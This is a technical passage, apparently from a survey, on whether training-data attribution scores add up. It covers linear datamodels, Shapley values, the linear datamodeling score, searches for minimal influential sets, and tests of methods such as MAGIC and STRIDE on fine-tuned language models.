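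If v is additive, every one of these curves is flat. Fitting linear datamodels at two inclusion fractions therefore tests additivity, and a coefficient that changes by more than the noise belongs to an example that interacts with others. The test can miss some interactions, since Heidari and colleagues show that a curve can be flat if an example's interactions of the same order cancel out. Using a second inclusion fraction also doubles the number of training runs, or more than doubles it if small subsets need more models, as the numbers for CIFAR-10 suggest.

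In the simplest cases, the slope of the curve shows the kind of interaction. For k substitutes, the curve is (1 − t)^(k−1), which falls from 1 to 0 as the training set grows. For k examples that are all necessary, it is t^(k−1), which rises from 0 to 1. The two curves cross at t = ½, so a linear datamodel fitted to random halves gives ten substitutes the same scores as ten necessary examples, even though deleting any one of the substitutes has no effect and deleting any one of the necessary examples ends the behaviour.

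### Shapley and Banzhaf values

The Shapley value and the related Banzhaf value are also averages along this curve. Both average the change in the target from adding an example to each subset of the others, but they weight the subsets differently.

The Banzhaf value weights every subset equally, which is equivalent to including each of the other examples with probability one half, so it equals g_i(½). Nearly all subsets of a large training set contain about half of it. With 50,000 examples, more than 99% of the subsets contain between 49.3% and 50.7% of the data. Very small and nearly complete training sets therefore have almost no influence on a Banzhaf value.

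The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight and divides that weight equally among the subsets of that size. The Shapley value is therefore the area under the curve from t = 0 to t = 1.

| Score | Each of k substitutes | Each of k necessary examples | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | What would deleting this example from the full training set change? |
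| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(k−1) | 1/2^(k−1) | What does this example add, on average, to a random half of the others? |
| Shapley value | 1/k | 1/k | What share of the total effect should this example get credit for? |
| Linear datamodel at α | (1 − α)^(k−1) | α^(k−1) | What does this example add, on average, to a random share α of the others? |

Shapley values always add up to the difference between training on everything and training on nothing, which is 1 for the ten substitutes. Their Banzhaf values add up to only 0.02.

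Shapley values are the same for substitutes and for necessary examples, so they cannot be used to tell whether deleting one example would do nothing or end the behaviour. They also depend heavily on very small training sets. For ten substitutes, about 65% of each Shapley value comes from subsets with less than a tenth of the data. A neural network trained on so little data may barely perform the task, and much of the value would then come from models that nobody would use.

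### When a linear fit is enough

A linear fit is good when most of the variation in the target comes from examples acting separately. Saunshi and colleagues make this precise with harmonic analysis, which splits a function into uncorrelated parts. They replace each z_i, the indicator for example i, by (z_i − α)/√(α(1 − α)), which has mean 0 and variance 1 over random subsets. In these variables, v is still a sum of terms for single examples, pairs, triples and so on, but the terms are now uncorrelated, so the variance of v is the sum of the variances from each order. The best linear fit captures all the variance from single-example terms and none from higher-order terms.

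The size of each contribution depends on α, so the linear fit for ten substitutes is much better at α = 0.1 than at α = 0.5, even though the function v is the same.

Saunshi and colleagues also found a way to estimate these contributions without fitting a datamodel. An experimenter draws pairs of random training sets that overlap more than chance by an adjustable amount ρ, trains a model on each set, and multiplies the two targets. The average product is

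B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …

where B₀ is the square of the average target and each later B is the variance contributed by interactions of that order, starting with single examples for B₁. Measuring the average product at a few values of ρ and fitting a curve gives estimates of B₀ and B₁, and the total less these two is the error of the best linear fit. The number of models needed depends on the precision required but not on the number of training examples, whereas a regression may need more models than there are examples.

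They applied this to the margins of 1,000 test examples, and for almost half of the examples, interactions made up less than 10% of the total. However, this total includes B₀, which does not reflect variation between training sets. A target that hardly varies can therefore appear almost perfectly linear. For the ten substitutes at α = 0.5, interactions make up only 0.1% of the total but 99% of the variance.

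The same problem complicates another of their results. The linear fit looked best for test examples the models classified confidently, rightly or wrongly, and worst for those near the boundary between two classes. Some of this pattern may come from the measure alone, because a confident classification has a large average margin, which makes B₀ large and the share of interactions small.

Saunshi and colleagues also show that a linear fit can fail badly on a plausible kind of behaviour. Suppose a model answers a question correctly if its training data include more than half of a set of related examples. When α is above one half, a random subset almost always includes enough of them, so adding one more rarely changes the answer. They prove that the effect of removing a large part of the set can exceed the sum of the individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the number removed.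 With 101 related examples and α = 0.75, the coefficients of all 101 add up to about 0.000005, although the model stops answering correctly when they are all removed.

Real classifiers seem to behave much better than this. Saunshi and colleagues note that in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the effect of removing images grew roughly in proportion to the number removed, or more slowly. They suggest that the choice of target partly explains this. Unlike the margin, a probability cannot rise above 1, so further evidence has almost no effect on it once a model is nearly certain.

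Suppose the log-odds of a behaviour, log(p/(1 − p)) where p is the probability that it occurs, are −6 without any of a set of 100 training examples. If each example adds 0.12, the log-odds with all 100 are +6.

| Target | Sum of 100 leave-one-out effects | Effect of removing all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 12 | 12 |
| Probability | 0.03 | 0.995 |

The examples' effects add exactly in log-odds, but the examples look almost completely redundant when measured in probability. An auditor who cares about how often a behaviour occurs could therefore sum the effects in log-odds and convert the total to a probability.

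This removes only the redundancy caused by the limits of the probability scale. If one source teaches the model a fact and a second adds nothing, the log-odds level off too. The ten copies in the ridge example are redundant even though that example involves no probabilities.

With few enough groups of data, one can train on every combination and measure the interactions exactly. Heidari and colleagues sorted arithmetic problems by length into four types, split each type at random into two groups, and trained a model on all 256 combinations of the eight groups, three times each. Interactions accounted for as much as 66% of the variance in accuracy partway through training and about 22% at the end. The two groups of the longest problems were complementary around the time the models learned to solve such problems, but redundant by the end of training. Whether a linear fit is adequate can therefore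 depend on when training stops.

### The linear datamodeling score

Few projects can afford to train hundreds of thousands of models, so most attribution methods calculate scores from one or a few. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed a test for such scores in *TRAK*, which also introduced the attribution method of that name. The test, called the linear datamodeling score or LDS, has three steps:

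1. Draw random subsets of the training set with inclusion fraction α and train a model on each.
2. For a given query, add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the actual targets, then average it over many queries.

An LDS of 1 means the sums rank the subsets in the right order. The test needs far fewer models than a datamodel, usually 100 to 500. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes additivity, as nearly all attribution methods do.

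The main weakness of the LDS for studying redundancy is that random subsets rarely omit a whole group of substitutes. At α = 0.5, on average one subset in 1,024 omits all ten substitutes, so a test with 500 subsets has a 39% chance of including at least one such subset. Suppose the target also depends on many other examples, whose effects are additive, and an attribution method scores those examples correctly but gives each of the ten substitutes a zero. In a test with 1,000 subsets, one of which omits all ten, the method's LDS would still be at least 0.99.

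Gradual redundancy is even harder to detect this way. In the ridge example with 100 copies instead of ten, a training set with c copies gives the feature a weight of c/(c + 1). A random half of the data contains about 50 copies, give or take five. The curve is nearly straight over this narrow range, so a linear fit explains 98% of the variance. Its LDS is exactly 1 because more copies always mean a higher weight. Yet its 100 coefficients add up to 0.04, while removing all the copies lowers the weight by 0.99. The predicted group effect is therefore 25 times too small, despite the high R² and perfect LDS. The fit is accurate for training sets with about 50 copies, but removing the group takes the count from 100 to zero.

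Hu and colleagues object to the LDS more generally. They show that group effects are not additive even in linear regression, then ask whether a higher LDS reflects a better attribution method or only one that agrees more closely with a flawed assumption. They call for measures that account for interactions and the rest of the training set.

Heidari and colleagues add an example in which the attribution scores are exactly right and the LDS still fails. The model has four possible sources and succeeds if it has at least one of sources 1 and 2 and at least one of sources 3 and 4, as with the two facts that each had two sources. By symmetry, every source has a Shapley value of ¼. The scores of any two sources therefore sum to ½, although four of the six pairs lead to success and two lead to failure. The LDS on subsets of two is undefined because rank correlation is undefined when the prediction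 is constant.

The Shapley values would be the same if each source simply added ¼ to the target. Removing sources 1 and 2 would then halve the target, whereas in the original case it ends the behaviour. No test can distinguish these two functions from the four scores alone, because reducing a function to one number per source discards the interactions. In the retraining experiments of Heidari and colleagues, too, nonlinear datamodels often ranked subsets better by direct prediction than by summing the Shapley values derived from them.

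Still, there is a good case for the LDS. It compares predictions with the results of retraining, which need not be additive. If interactions dominate the differences between random subsets, every additive method will tend to score poorly. A high LDS is therefore evidence that the sums rank such subsets well, which answers part of Hu and colleagues' question. The alternatives also have serious problems. As Park and colleagues argue, judging by eye whether the top-ranked examples look relevant is subjective, checking scores against true leave-one-out effects or Shapley values takes too much compute, and success at a task such as finding mislabelled images may not carry over to other uses.

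Methods also differ widely in their LDS. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues found that standard influence estimates did much worse than datamodels, while TRAK could match datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Influence estimates and datamodels are both additive, so additivity cannot explain the gap between them.

Additive scores of this kind can also help choose training data. Engstrom and colleagues used a version of TRAK to choose training text from about 217 million web passages. They trained language models with 125 million parameters on the passages whose scores predicted the lowest loss on a given task. On four tasks, these models did as well as a larger model trained on random passages with ten times the compute. Two common methods that choose text resembling the task did not consistently beat random selection. In Heo and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, however, additive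 influence scores did worse than random selection on most tasks. Scores that ignore interactions can therefore select useful data in some settings but not in others.

For audits, the experimenter could address the test's main weakness by sorting similar examples into clusters and randomly including or excluding each cluster as a whole. At α = 0.5, a cluster of ten substitutes is then missing from half of the subsets, and a method that gives all ten a score of zero will visibly fail. The experimenter should also compare the predicted and actual sizes of the effects, since the ridge example shows that a perfect ranking can hide a large error.

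## Searching for the smallest set whose removal changes a prediction

Testing whole clusters works only if the auditor already knows which examples belong together. An auditor who starts from one surprising answer has to search for the examples behind it. The auditor can choose a limit k and look for the set G of at most k examples with the largest group effect, v(D) − v(D∖G). Alternatively, the auditor can choose a threshold, such as the point where a classifier changes its answer, and look for the smallest set whose removal crosses it. Solving the first problem for every k also solves the second.

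Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) posed the problem for economics in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, asking whether a published result depends on a handful of observations. Trying every set is impractical. A dataset of 400 observations has more than a billion sets of four, and checking them at one second per analysis would take 33 years.

There may be no fast method that finds the smallest set in every case. Hu and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that a closely related problem, in which the target itself depends on the removed set, is NP-hard even in linear regression. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every large case.

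Special cases can still be easy. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023) solves the case of a study that only compares treated with untreated people, where the estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. To lower it as much as possible with k deletions, one deletes the treated people with the highest outcomes and the untreated people with the lowest, so one only has to choose how many of the k deletions to make in each group.

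### One-pass greedy selection

Broderick and colleagues' method works for many kinds of model. It computes an influence score for every example, sorts the scores and removes the top k examples. To change the prediction by a required amount, it instead goes down the list until the scores add up to that amount. If the scores were exact and the effects additive, no other set of the same size would change the prediction more.

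Rerunning the analysis once without the chosen k examples shows how much their removal changes the result. The largest change that k deletions can produce is at least this big, however rough the scores used to choose the examples were.

One of their examples is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was a loss of $4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one particular household changes the estimate to a gain of $0.40, which is less surprising than it sounds because the original estimate was already statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect of removing 15 households is harder to dismiss, because the estimate becomes a gain of $7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which would count as statistically significant.

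### Refitting after each removal

One-pass selection scores every example against the full training set, so it does not account for how one removal changes the effect of the next. Hu and colleagues study a refinement that Kuschnig and colleagues proposed in 2021, an adaptive greedy method that removes the top example, refits the model, recomputes all the scores and repeats.

Refitting after each removal handles cancellation well. In the earlier example of a line with one high point at each end, removing both points lowers the prediction less than removing only the right-hand one. If these points have the two highest scores, one-pass selection with a budget of two still removes both. The adaptive method removes the right-hand point and refits. Removing the other point would now raise the prediction, so the method keeps it. Hu and colleagues prove that the adaptive method finds the best set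 of at most two examples in such cases if that set contains the most influential single example.

That condition can fail when the training set contains a cluster. For example, suppose the training set contains the ten copies from the ridge example and ten other examples, each with its own feature and a label of 0.1. The query has all eleven features. Each of the other examples contributes 0.05 to the prediction and the copies together contribute 0.909, so the prediction is 1.409.

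With a budget of ten removals, the best choice is to remove the ten copies, which lowers the prediction by 0.909. But removing a single copy lowers it by only 0.009, while removing any one of the ten other examples lowers it by 0.05. One-pass selection therefore removes the ten other examples, for a total drop of 0.5. The adaptive method does the same, because removing those examples leaves the copies' scores unchanged.

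With a budget of nine, the greedy choice would have been right, because removing nine of the other examples changes the prediction by 0.45, while removing nine copies changes it by only 0.41. The best set of nine and the best set of ten have no examples in common, so a method that adds examples to the set one at a time and never drops any cannot find both.

In Huang and colleagues' test, refitting found the whole cluster of ten. A cluster point ranked first, and each deletion exposed the next. The method goes wrong when a point outside the cluster ranks first.

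Greedy methods are usually guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible value when the effects are submodular, meaning that each addition to the set contributes less as the set grows. This guarantee doesn't cover redundant examples such as the ten copies, because each removal has a larger effect than the one before. Hu and colleagues find that even a second-order approximation of the group effect is not submodular in general, and they expect approximate solutions to be hard to find too.

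On real data, refitting still helped. Hu and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings:

- a linear regression on the concrete data, with the prediction for a test point as the target
- a logistic regression on Waveform, a small table of simulated signals, with the log-odds of the correct class as the target
- a two-layer neural network on MNIST, with the same log-odds as the target

The one-pass method used exact leave-one-out effects in the linear regression and influence scores in the other two settings. The adaptive method had the larger average effect at every set size in all three settings, and it also had the larger effect on more of the individual test points. For the network, refitting five models after every removal would have taken too much computation, so the researchers approximated that step.

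These experiments compare two heuristics. They show that allowing for interactions improves the search, but the best sets could have much larger effects than the sets either method found.

### An exact search for one coefficient

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give a fast and exact method for the case where the target is a single regression coefficient. Suppose a line through the origin predicts y from x, and let r_i be its error on example i (label minus prediction). Removing G lowers the slope by exactly

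(Σ x_i·r_i, summed over i in G) / (Σ x_i², summed over i not in G)

The numerator measures how strongly the removed examples pulled the slope up. The denominator is the curvature of the remaining data. The influence function has the same numerator but divides by the curvature of the full dataset.

The numerator and the denominator each change by a fixed amount per example, although their ratio does not. Konrad and Kuschnig use this to turn the search into a series of rankings, with an optimisation method published by Dinkelbach in 1967:

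1. Start with a guess η = 0 for the largest possible drop.
2. Give each example the score x_i·r_i + η·x_i² and take the k highest.
3. Compute the actual drop from removing those k examples and make it the new η.
4. Repeat until the set stops changing.

The second term raises the score of examples that supply a lot of curvature, and it matters more as the guess rises. This effect appears in a small dataset with two points at (3, 3), two at (1, 3.5) and ten at (1, 0), where the slope is 0.833 and the goal is to find the two points whose removal lowers it most.

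| Search | Points removed | Drop in the slope |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass greedy | Both at (1, 3.5) | 0.190 |
| Adaptive greedy, with exact single effects | One at (1, 3.5) and one at (3, 3) | 0.208 |
| Konrad and Kuschnig's method | Both at (3, 3) | 0.250 |

With η = 0, the points at (1, 3.5) score 2.67 and those at (3, 3) score 1.5, so the first round picks the same pair as one-pass selection. That pair gives a new η of 0.190. The scores become 2.86 and 3.21, so the second round picks the points at (3, 3), which are the right pair. A third round picks them again, and the search stops.

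Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the method always finds the best set of size k. In simulations small enough to check every set, it matched the optimum in every run, with more than 10,000 runs of each design. On a million observations, it took less than 0.2 seconds to find the best 100,000 to remove.

They applied it to seven trials of small loans, including the one in Mexico. The best smaller set was often not contained in the best larger one, as with the sets of nine and ten above. The adaptive greedy method usually came close to the largest possible effect, while choosing different observations from those in the best set. In a trial from Mongolia, however, it could not recover from one early choice, and it fell further short of the largest possible effect as the sets grew.

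The proof covers only targets that have this ratio form. When a regression has other variables, Konrad and Kuschnig subtract the part of x and y that those variables predict and keep that adjustment fixed during the search. Retraining from scratch would recompute it. Most neural network predictions have no such formula.

### Scoring a set by the uncertainty it resolves

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* changes the thing to be maximised. It scores a set by how much less certain the model would be about the query without it. The method approximates the trained network by a Gaussian process, in effect a Bayesian linear regression on the network's gradients, and the score is

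½ · log(variance of the prediction without G / variance with all the data)

This "information loss" is not additive, and it reflects redundancy. In the ridge example, with noise and prior variances of 1, removing one copy gives a loss of 0.05 and removing all ten gives a loss of 1.20. The single-copy losses sum to 40% of the group loss, whereas the single-copy effects on the weight summed to only 10% of the group effect.

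The score ignores the training labels, so examples that push the prediction up count as much as examples that push it down. Removing a high-scoring set therefore may not flip the prediction. Information loss is also not submodular, so a greedy search is not guaranteed to find a near-optimal set.

The paper therefore also proposes information gain, which measures how much certainty the model would gain from training on G alone. It describes this score as submodular and claims the 63% guarantee for it, but the score is not submodular for every dataset. Suppose one example measures the sum of the queried quantity and an unknown offset, and another measures only the offset. The second example gives no information about the queried quantity by itself, but it helps once the first is present, which violates the diminishing returns that submodularity requires.

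Maximising information gain also does not guarantee a large removal effect. The paper proves that the two scores agree when the assumed noise is very large, but both then approach a plain sum over the members of the set, so they are sure to agree only where interactions no longer matter.

The experiments are more encouraging. For each of 100 correctly classified images, the researchers removed the training examples that a method selected, retrained the model, and checked whether it now misclassified the image. They did the same with the language model BERT on 50 queries from RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

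On pictures of clothing, removing the training examples chosen by the information scores flipped clearly more predictions than removing those chosen by any other method, at every set size. On CIFAR-10, the information scores did only slightly better than TRAK. On RTE, an influence function did better for small sets, but the information scores did about as well for large ones. All methods could choose only from training examples in the query's class, which may have helped the information scores because they ignore labels.

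In a second experiment, the researchers created mistakes with a known cause. They added a small patch to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, 50 per class, and changed those images' labels, so the network learned to misclassify any image with the patch. They then used each method to look for the 50 training images behind such a mistake.

| Method | Share of the planted images among its top 50 |
|---|---|
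| Information loss | 100% |
| Similarity of the network's internal features | 98.5% |
| Influence function | 5.8% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |

Fifty images that teach the same trick are probably redundant, which could explain why both methods that add up scores for individual images did badly. But a plain similarity search did almost as well as information loss, so finding the images did not require a score for whole sets. The experiment also tested only whether the methods could find the images, not whether their scores predict the effect of deleting them.

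### How many removals flipped a prediction

Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels, the linear fits to models trained on random subsets, to guide a search on CIFAR-10. For a given test image, they removed the 10 training images with the highest coefficients and retrained, then did the same with 20, 40 and so on. They estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero, and increased that number by 20% to be cautious.

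By this estimate, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to change the prediction for about half of 300 random test images. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough. The researchers then trained several models without each estimated set, and for over 90% of the test images, those models got the image wrong on average. This last step is essential for neural networks, because a search through noisy results will favour sets that looked influential by luck.

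A better search finds smaller sets. To flip the predictions for a fifth of the images, the datamodel search had to remove 40 training examples per image, while the best of the other scoring methods had to remove more than 600. Using only that other method would make the same predictions seem far more robust. The datamodel search may also have missed smaller sets, since a datamodel gives almost no weight to examples with many substitutes.

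*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) ran a similar search on five binary text classification tasks, using logistic regression on either word counts or BERT embeddings. The search starts with the set that one-pass selection finds, approximates the model trained without it, recomputes the scores of its members and tries to make the set smaller. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for word counts and the second is for BERT.

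| Task | Training examples | Test cases where the search returned a set | Test cases where retraining flipped the prediction | Average size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 78% / 79% | 78% / 72% | 151 / 303 |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 12% / 9% | 11% / 8% | 134 / 135 |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 91% / 83% | 91% / 71% | 345 / 327 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 67% / 53% | 60% / 44% | 415 / 239 |
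| Tweets | 18,000 | 99% / 90% | 91% / 68% | 177 / 569 |

The sets were usually a few per cent of the training data, and some were much smaller. The model wrongly labelled one favourable film review as negative, and removing a single negative training review that shared some of its words corrected the mistake. Confident predictions also flipped in this way, so a high probability does not rule out a small decisive set.

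With BERT features on the tweets, the search cut the average set size from 858 to 569, but the share of predictions that flipped on retraining also fell, from 73% to 68%. About a quarter of the sets it returned for that task did not flip the prediction when removed.

### What a failed search leaves open

If retraining without a set of examples flips the prediction, the size of that set is an upper limit on the number of removals needed. Yang and colleagues point out that several distinct sets might each flip the same prediction, which makes it harder to attribute the prediction to any one of them.

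A failed search does not show that no sufficient set exists. Yang and colleagues' search found no set for about nine in ten essays, even after considering the whole training set. Yet a sufficient set almost certainly exists for each of them. Only 10% of the training essays had the top grade, and a model retrained after removing the rest would give nearly every essay the top grade. The search failed in these cases because the scores did not add up to the required change. It is unknown whether any small set would have worked.

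The ridge example with twenty training examples shows how a search can miss a small set. Suppose the model's answer changes when the prediction drops from 1.409 to below 0.7. Removing the ten copies is enough to change it. But the leave-one-out effects of all twenty examples add up to only 0.59, less than the 0.71 required, so a one-pass search finds no set. The adaptive method removes the ten other examples first and then eight copies, and returns a set of 18.

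Showing that no small set exists requires a method that proves a lower limit on the set's size. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, provide one for linear regressions with few variables. On a dataset of Boston house prices, some of their estimates were up to three times better than those of the greedy method, and they could certify that some conclusions would survive the removal of most of the data. According to *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2024), such a result is informative because it holds no matter which small part of the population is missing.

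Konrad and Kuschnig's method gives both limits because it finds the best set of every size. They used it on a regression that predicts how similar two sentences are, fitted to 5,749 sentence pairs. For one pair with a predicted similarity of 0.81, the smallest set whose removal pushes the prediction above 1 contains 2,545 training pairs, if the inputs stay fixed.

These guarantees all depend on the simple form of linear regression. For a neural network, an auditor can at least search over clusters as well as single examples. In the ridge example, removing the ten copies as one unit produces a drop of 0.909, so a search that includes this cluster picks it first. The method needs a good clustering, and it will still miss substitutes that don't resemble one another.

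## How well additive predictions hold for fine-tuned language models

For a fine-tuned language model, no formula gives the effect of every deletion, so researchers test additive scores against retraining. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between summed scores and the results of training on random subsets. Published values for language models range from about 0.1 to 0.97. A low value could mean that the training examples interact, so no additive scores would predict well, or that the effects do add up but the attribution method estimated them badly.

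Seed noise lowers the LDS too. For an ordinary correlation, the three causes multiply:

correlation = c · √A · √R

Here the best additive scores explain a share A of the variance in v(S) across subsets. The correlation between the method's sums and the sums of those scores is c, and R is the share of the variation in measured outcomes that does not come from seed noise. The formula is exact because the residual of the best additive fit is uncorrelated with every additive prediction. It is only approximate for the LDS, which uses ranks.

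A low LDS is weak evidence about interactions, because poor estimates or noise can also lower it. An LDS of 0.16 could come from poor estimates alone (c = 0.16), with perfectly additive effects and no noise. It could also come from perfect estimates of the best additive scores if interactions make up 97% of the variance, or from three moderate problems together, such as c = 0.5, A = 0.5 and R = 0.2.

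A high LDS is more informative, because none of the three factors can exceed 1. If one method reaches a correlation of 0.9, A must be at least 0.81 for that model, training set and subset size. If another method scores only 0.2 on the same retrained models, its estimates must be poor.

### Differentiating through the training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) remove the seed noise and nearly all of the estimation error. They fix the starting parameters, the order of the examples and every other source of chance, so the same data always produce the same model and R is 1. This slightly changes the target from v(S), which is an average over runs, to the outcome of one particular training run.

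Each example i has a weight w_i that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 means normal training, and a weight of 0 removes the example without changing the number of steps or the make-up of the other batches. The score of example i is the derivative of the target with respect to w_i when all the weights are 1. The standard influence function gets this derivative from a formula that assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of a large network. Ilyas and Engstrom instead apply the chain rule to the training run itself, working backwards:

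1. Calculate how the target depends on the final parameters.
2. Reload the model and the batch from the last training step, and calculate how the weight of each example in that batch affected the target through that step.
3. Carry the gradient back through the step, which shows how the target depends on the parameters before it.
4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each example's contributions from all the steps.

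In practice this takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and every new target needs its own backward pass. That is manageable for an audit of one behaviour, but thousands of queries would take far more compute.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (about 125 million parameters) for four epochs on 4,608 Wikipedia passages and used the loss on each of 50 other passages as a target. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B (about two billion parameters) on roughly 270,000 instructions and answers, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The targets for this model were the losses on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

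When random sets of 1% of the examples were removed from Gemma-2B's training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC (an influence function with an approximate curvature matrix) did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses almost exactly, whereas the other two methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude. For GPT-2, MAGIC's LDS was also close to 1 for small removals. For both models, it fell as the share removed rose to 20%.

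A correlation of 0.97 implies that additive scores can explain at least 94% of the variance between these training sets. The effects of random removals this small therefore nearly add up, so TRAK and EK-FAC failed because they estimated those effects poorly, not because of interactions.

Ilyas and Engstrom attribute the decline in MAGIC's LDS when 20% of the training data is removed to curvature, since their scores are slopes at the full training set and become less accurate as more data is removed. The decline is a sign of interactions but may exaggerate them, because a linear datamodel fitted to random subsets with 80% of the data might predict the same outcomes better. MAGIC's LDS at 20% is therefore only a lower limit on how additive those outcomes are.

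The results also depend on training that responds smoothly to the data, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the target. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so a tiny change in one example's weight can substantially change the course of training. Ilyas and Engstrom note that essentially no known attribution method can work in that case. For both language models, they added a small constant to the optimizer's update rule to keep the derivatives from becoming extremely large. Their experiments therefore show that the effects of small random removals can be nearly additive in fine-tuning, but this might not hold for a developer's own training recipe.

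### Scores from approximate methods

Most methods take less compute per query than MAGIC but score much lower on language models. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested TRAK on GPT-2. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that avoids the curvature matrix. The method makes many small random changes to the trained parameters and measures whether the losses on a training example and on the query rise and fall together. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that uses a model's internal activations instead of its gradients.

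| Method | Model and fine-tuning data | Retrained subsets | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | GPT-2, 4,656 passages of WikiText-2 | 50 | 0.16 |
| Bayesian influence function | Pythia-14M, Wikitext | 100, each with half the data | 0.11 |
| EK-FAC | Pythia-14M, Wikitext | 100, each with half the data | 0.22 |
| STRIDE | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 51,760 examples from Alpaca | 100 | 0.24 |
| STRIDE | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 100,000 examples from Tulu | 100 | 0.16 |
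| STRIDE | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 100,000 examples from FLAN | 100 | 0.19 |
| STRIDE | Qwen2.5-0.5B, 251,963 examples from SafeRLHF | 5 | 0.40 |

These figures cannot be ranked against one another or against MAGIC's 0.97. The models, data, queries and subsets all differ, so A and R differ too. Training on half the data, as in the Pythia experiment, is a much larger change than removing 1%. Ilyas and Engstrom also gave every retrained model the same random seed, which removes a source of noise present in ordinary retraining.

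The definition of the LDS may also vary. It normally ranks the subsets for each query, but Kreer and colleagues' formula, as written, ranks the queries within each subset and then averages over the subsets. A method could do well on that measure by predicting which queries are hard, without identifying which training data helped.

The scores within the Pythia experiment can be compared fairly because the methods had to predict the same outcomes. EK-FAC scored 0.22, twice as high as the Bayesian method, and a plain product of gradients, with no correction for curvature, scored 0.20. Kreer and colleagues attribute their Bayesian method's poor result to the difficulty of sampling nearby parameters in language models, which is an estimation problem. EK-FAC's score shows only that A is at least about 0.05 in this setting, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the examples interact.

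The same researchers repeated an image experiment, including the retraining, five times with different seeds. The scores of three attribution methods agreed within each repetition but varied substantially between repetitions. They conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions fail to capture the true effects of individual examples. A single published LDS could thus be well above or below the result of another run of the same experiment.

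### Additivity as an assumption

STRIDE explicitly assumes additivity and sparsity. Its first stage assigns each training example to several random subsets. For each subset, it learns a small adjustment to the model's output, calculated from the activations, that improves predictions on the examples in that subset. A penalty keeps the adjustment from changing predictions on other examples. A second penalty pushes the effects of all the adjustments towards a pattern that fixed scores for individual examples can explain.

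To attribute a query, STRIDE applies every adjustment and records how much each one lowers the loss. It then looks for scores whose sums match these changes. There are far more examples than subsets, so many sets of scores would fit. STRIDE chooses among them with the lasso, assuming that only a small fraction of the training data matters for any one prediction. If so, about k·log(n/k) subsets are enough in principle to find the k influential examples among n. For 50 influential examples among 11.4 million, this is roughly 600 subsets, up to a constant factor.

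STRIDE cannot test additivity, because one of its penalties enforces it. The adjustments also make the existing model better at predicting a subset, instead of imitating models retrained without it. This substitute takes less compute than retraining. Only the final comparison with retrained models checks additivity, and an LDS of 0.16 to 0.24 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Dagli and colleagues acknowledge that additivity may fail when the data distribution shifts a lot or when a model memorises.

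Redundancy would also conflict with the lasso's assumption that most scores are zero. If a hundred fine-tuning examples teach the model the same behavior, the lasso may set all their scores to zero, as it did for the ten substitutes in the linear datamodel.

The SafeRLHF result deserves little weight. With only five subsets, a rank correlation for one query has a standard error of about 0.5 if the scores are pure noise. Averaging over 500 queries reduces this error less than it would if the queries were independent, because all 500 depend on the same five retrained models.

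STRIDE's scores were similar for pre-training. Dagli and colleagues compared it with other methods on models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. STRIDE's LDS, measured on 256 subsets, was between 0.16 and 0.18 at every size. The next-best method scored between 0.14 and 0.16 on the three models small enough for it to run on.

These small correlations mattered little for choosing data. For each of 66 tasks in FLAN, the researchers fine-tuned a new model on the 1,000 examples that each method ranked highest. Models trained on STRIDE's selections averaged 49.7, compared with 43.0 for random selection. TF-IDF, which matches unusual words, reached 49.5 even though its LDS on FLAN was only 0.03. Success at choosing data is therefore poor evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing it.

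### Why fine-tuning might be close to linear

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works and often changes its parameters only slightly. If θ₀ stands for the pre-trained parameters and the change is small enough, the output for an input x is nearly a linear function of the parameters:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ · (θ − θ₀)

Fine-tuning then resembles linear regression, with each example's gradient at θ₀ as its features. These features stay fixed throughout training. Researchers call this the kernel view because the predictions depend on the data only through a kernel, a table of inner products between the examples' gradients.

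Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this description on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023). It often held when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word in a prompt. Such a prompt makes the new task similar to what the model learned in pre-training, so the model has to change little. Their experiments mostly used small training sets, and the description may not hold for instruction tuning with hundreds of thousands of examples.

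One result from Zhang, Deng and colleagues fits the kernel view. When they computed TRAK scores from GPT-2's gradients before fine-tuning, the LDS was 0.18, slightly higher than the 0.16 from the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning had greatly changed the features, the earlier gradients should have given a lower LDS. Both LDS values are low, though, so the result is only weak support.

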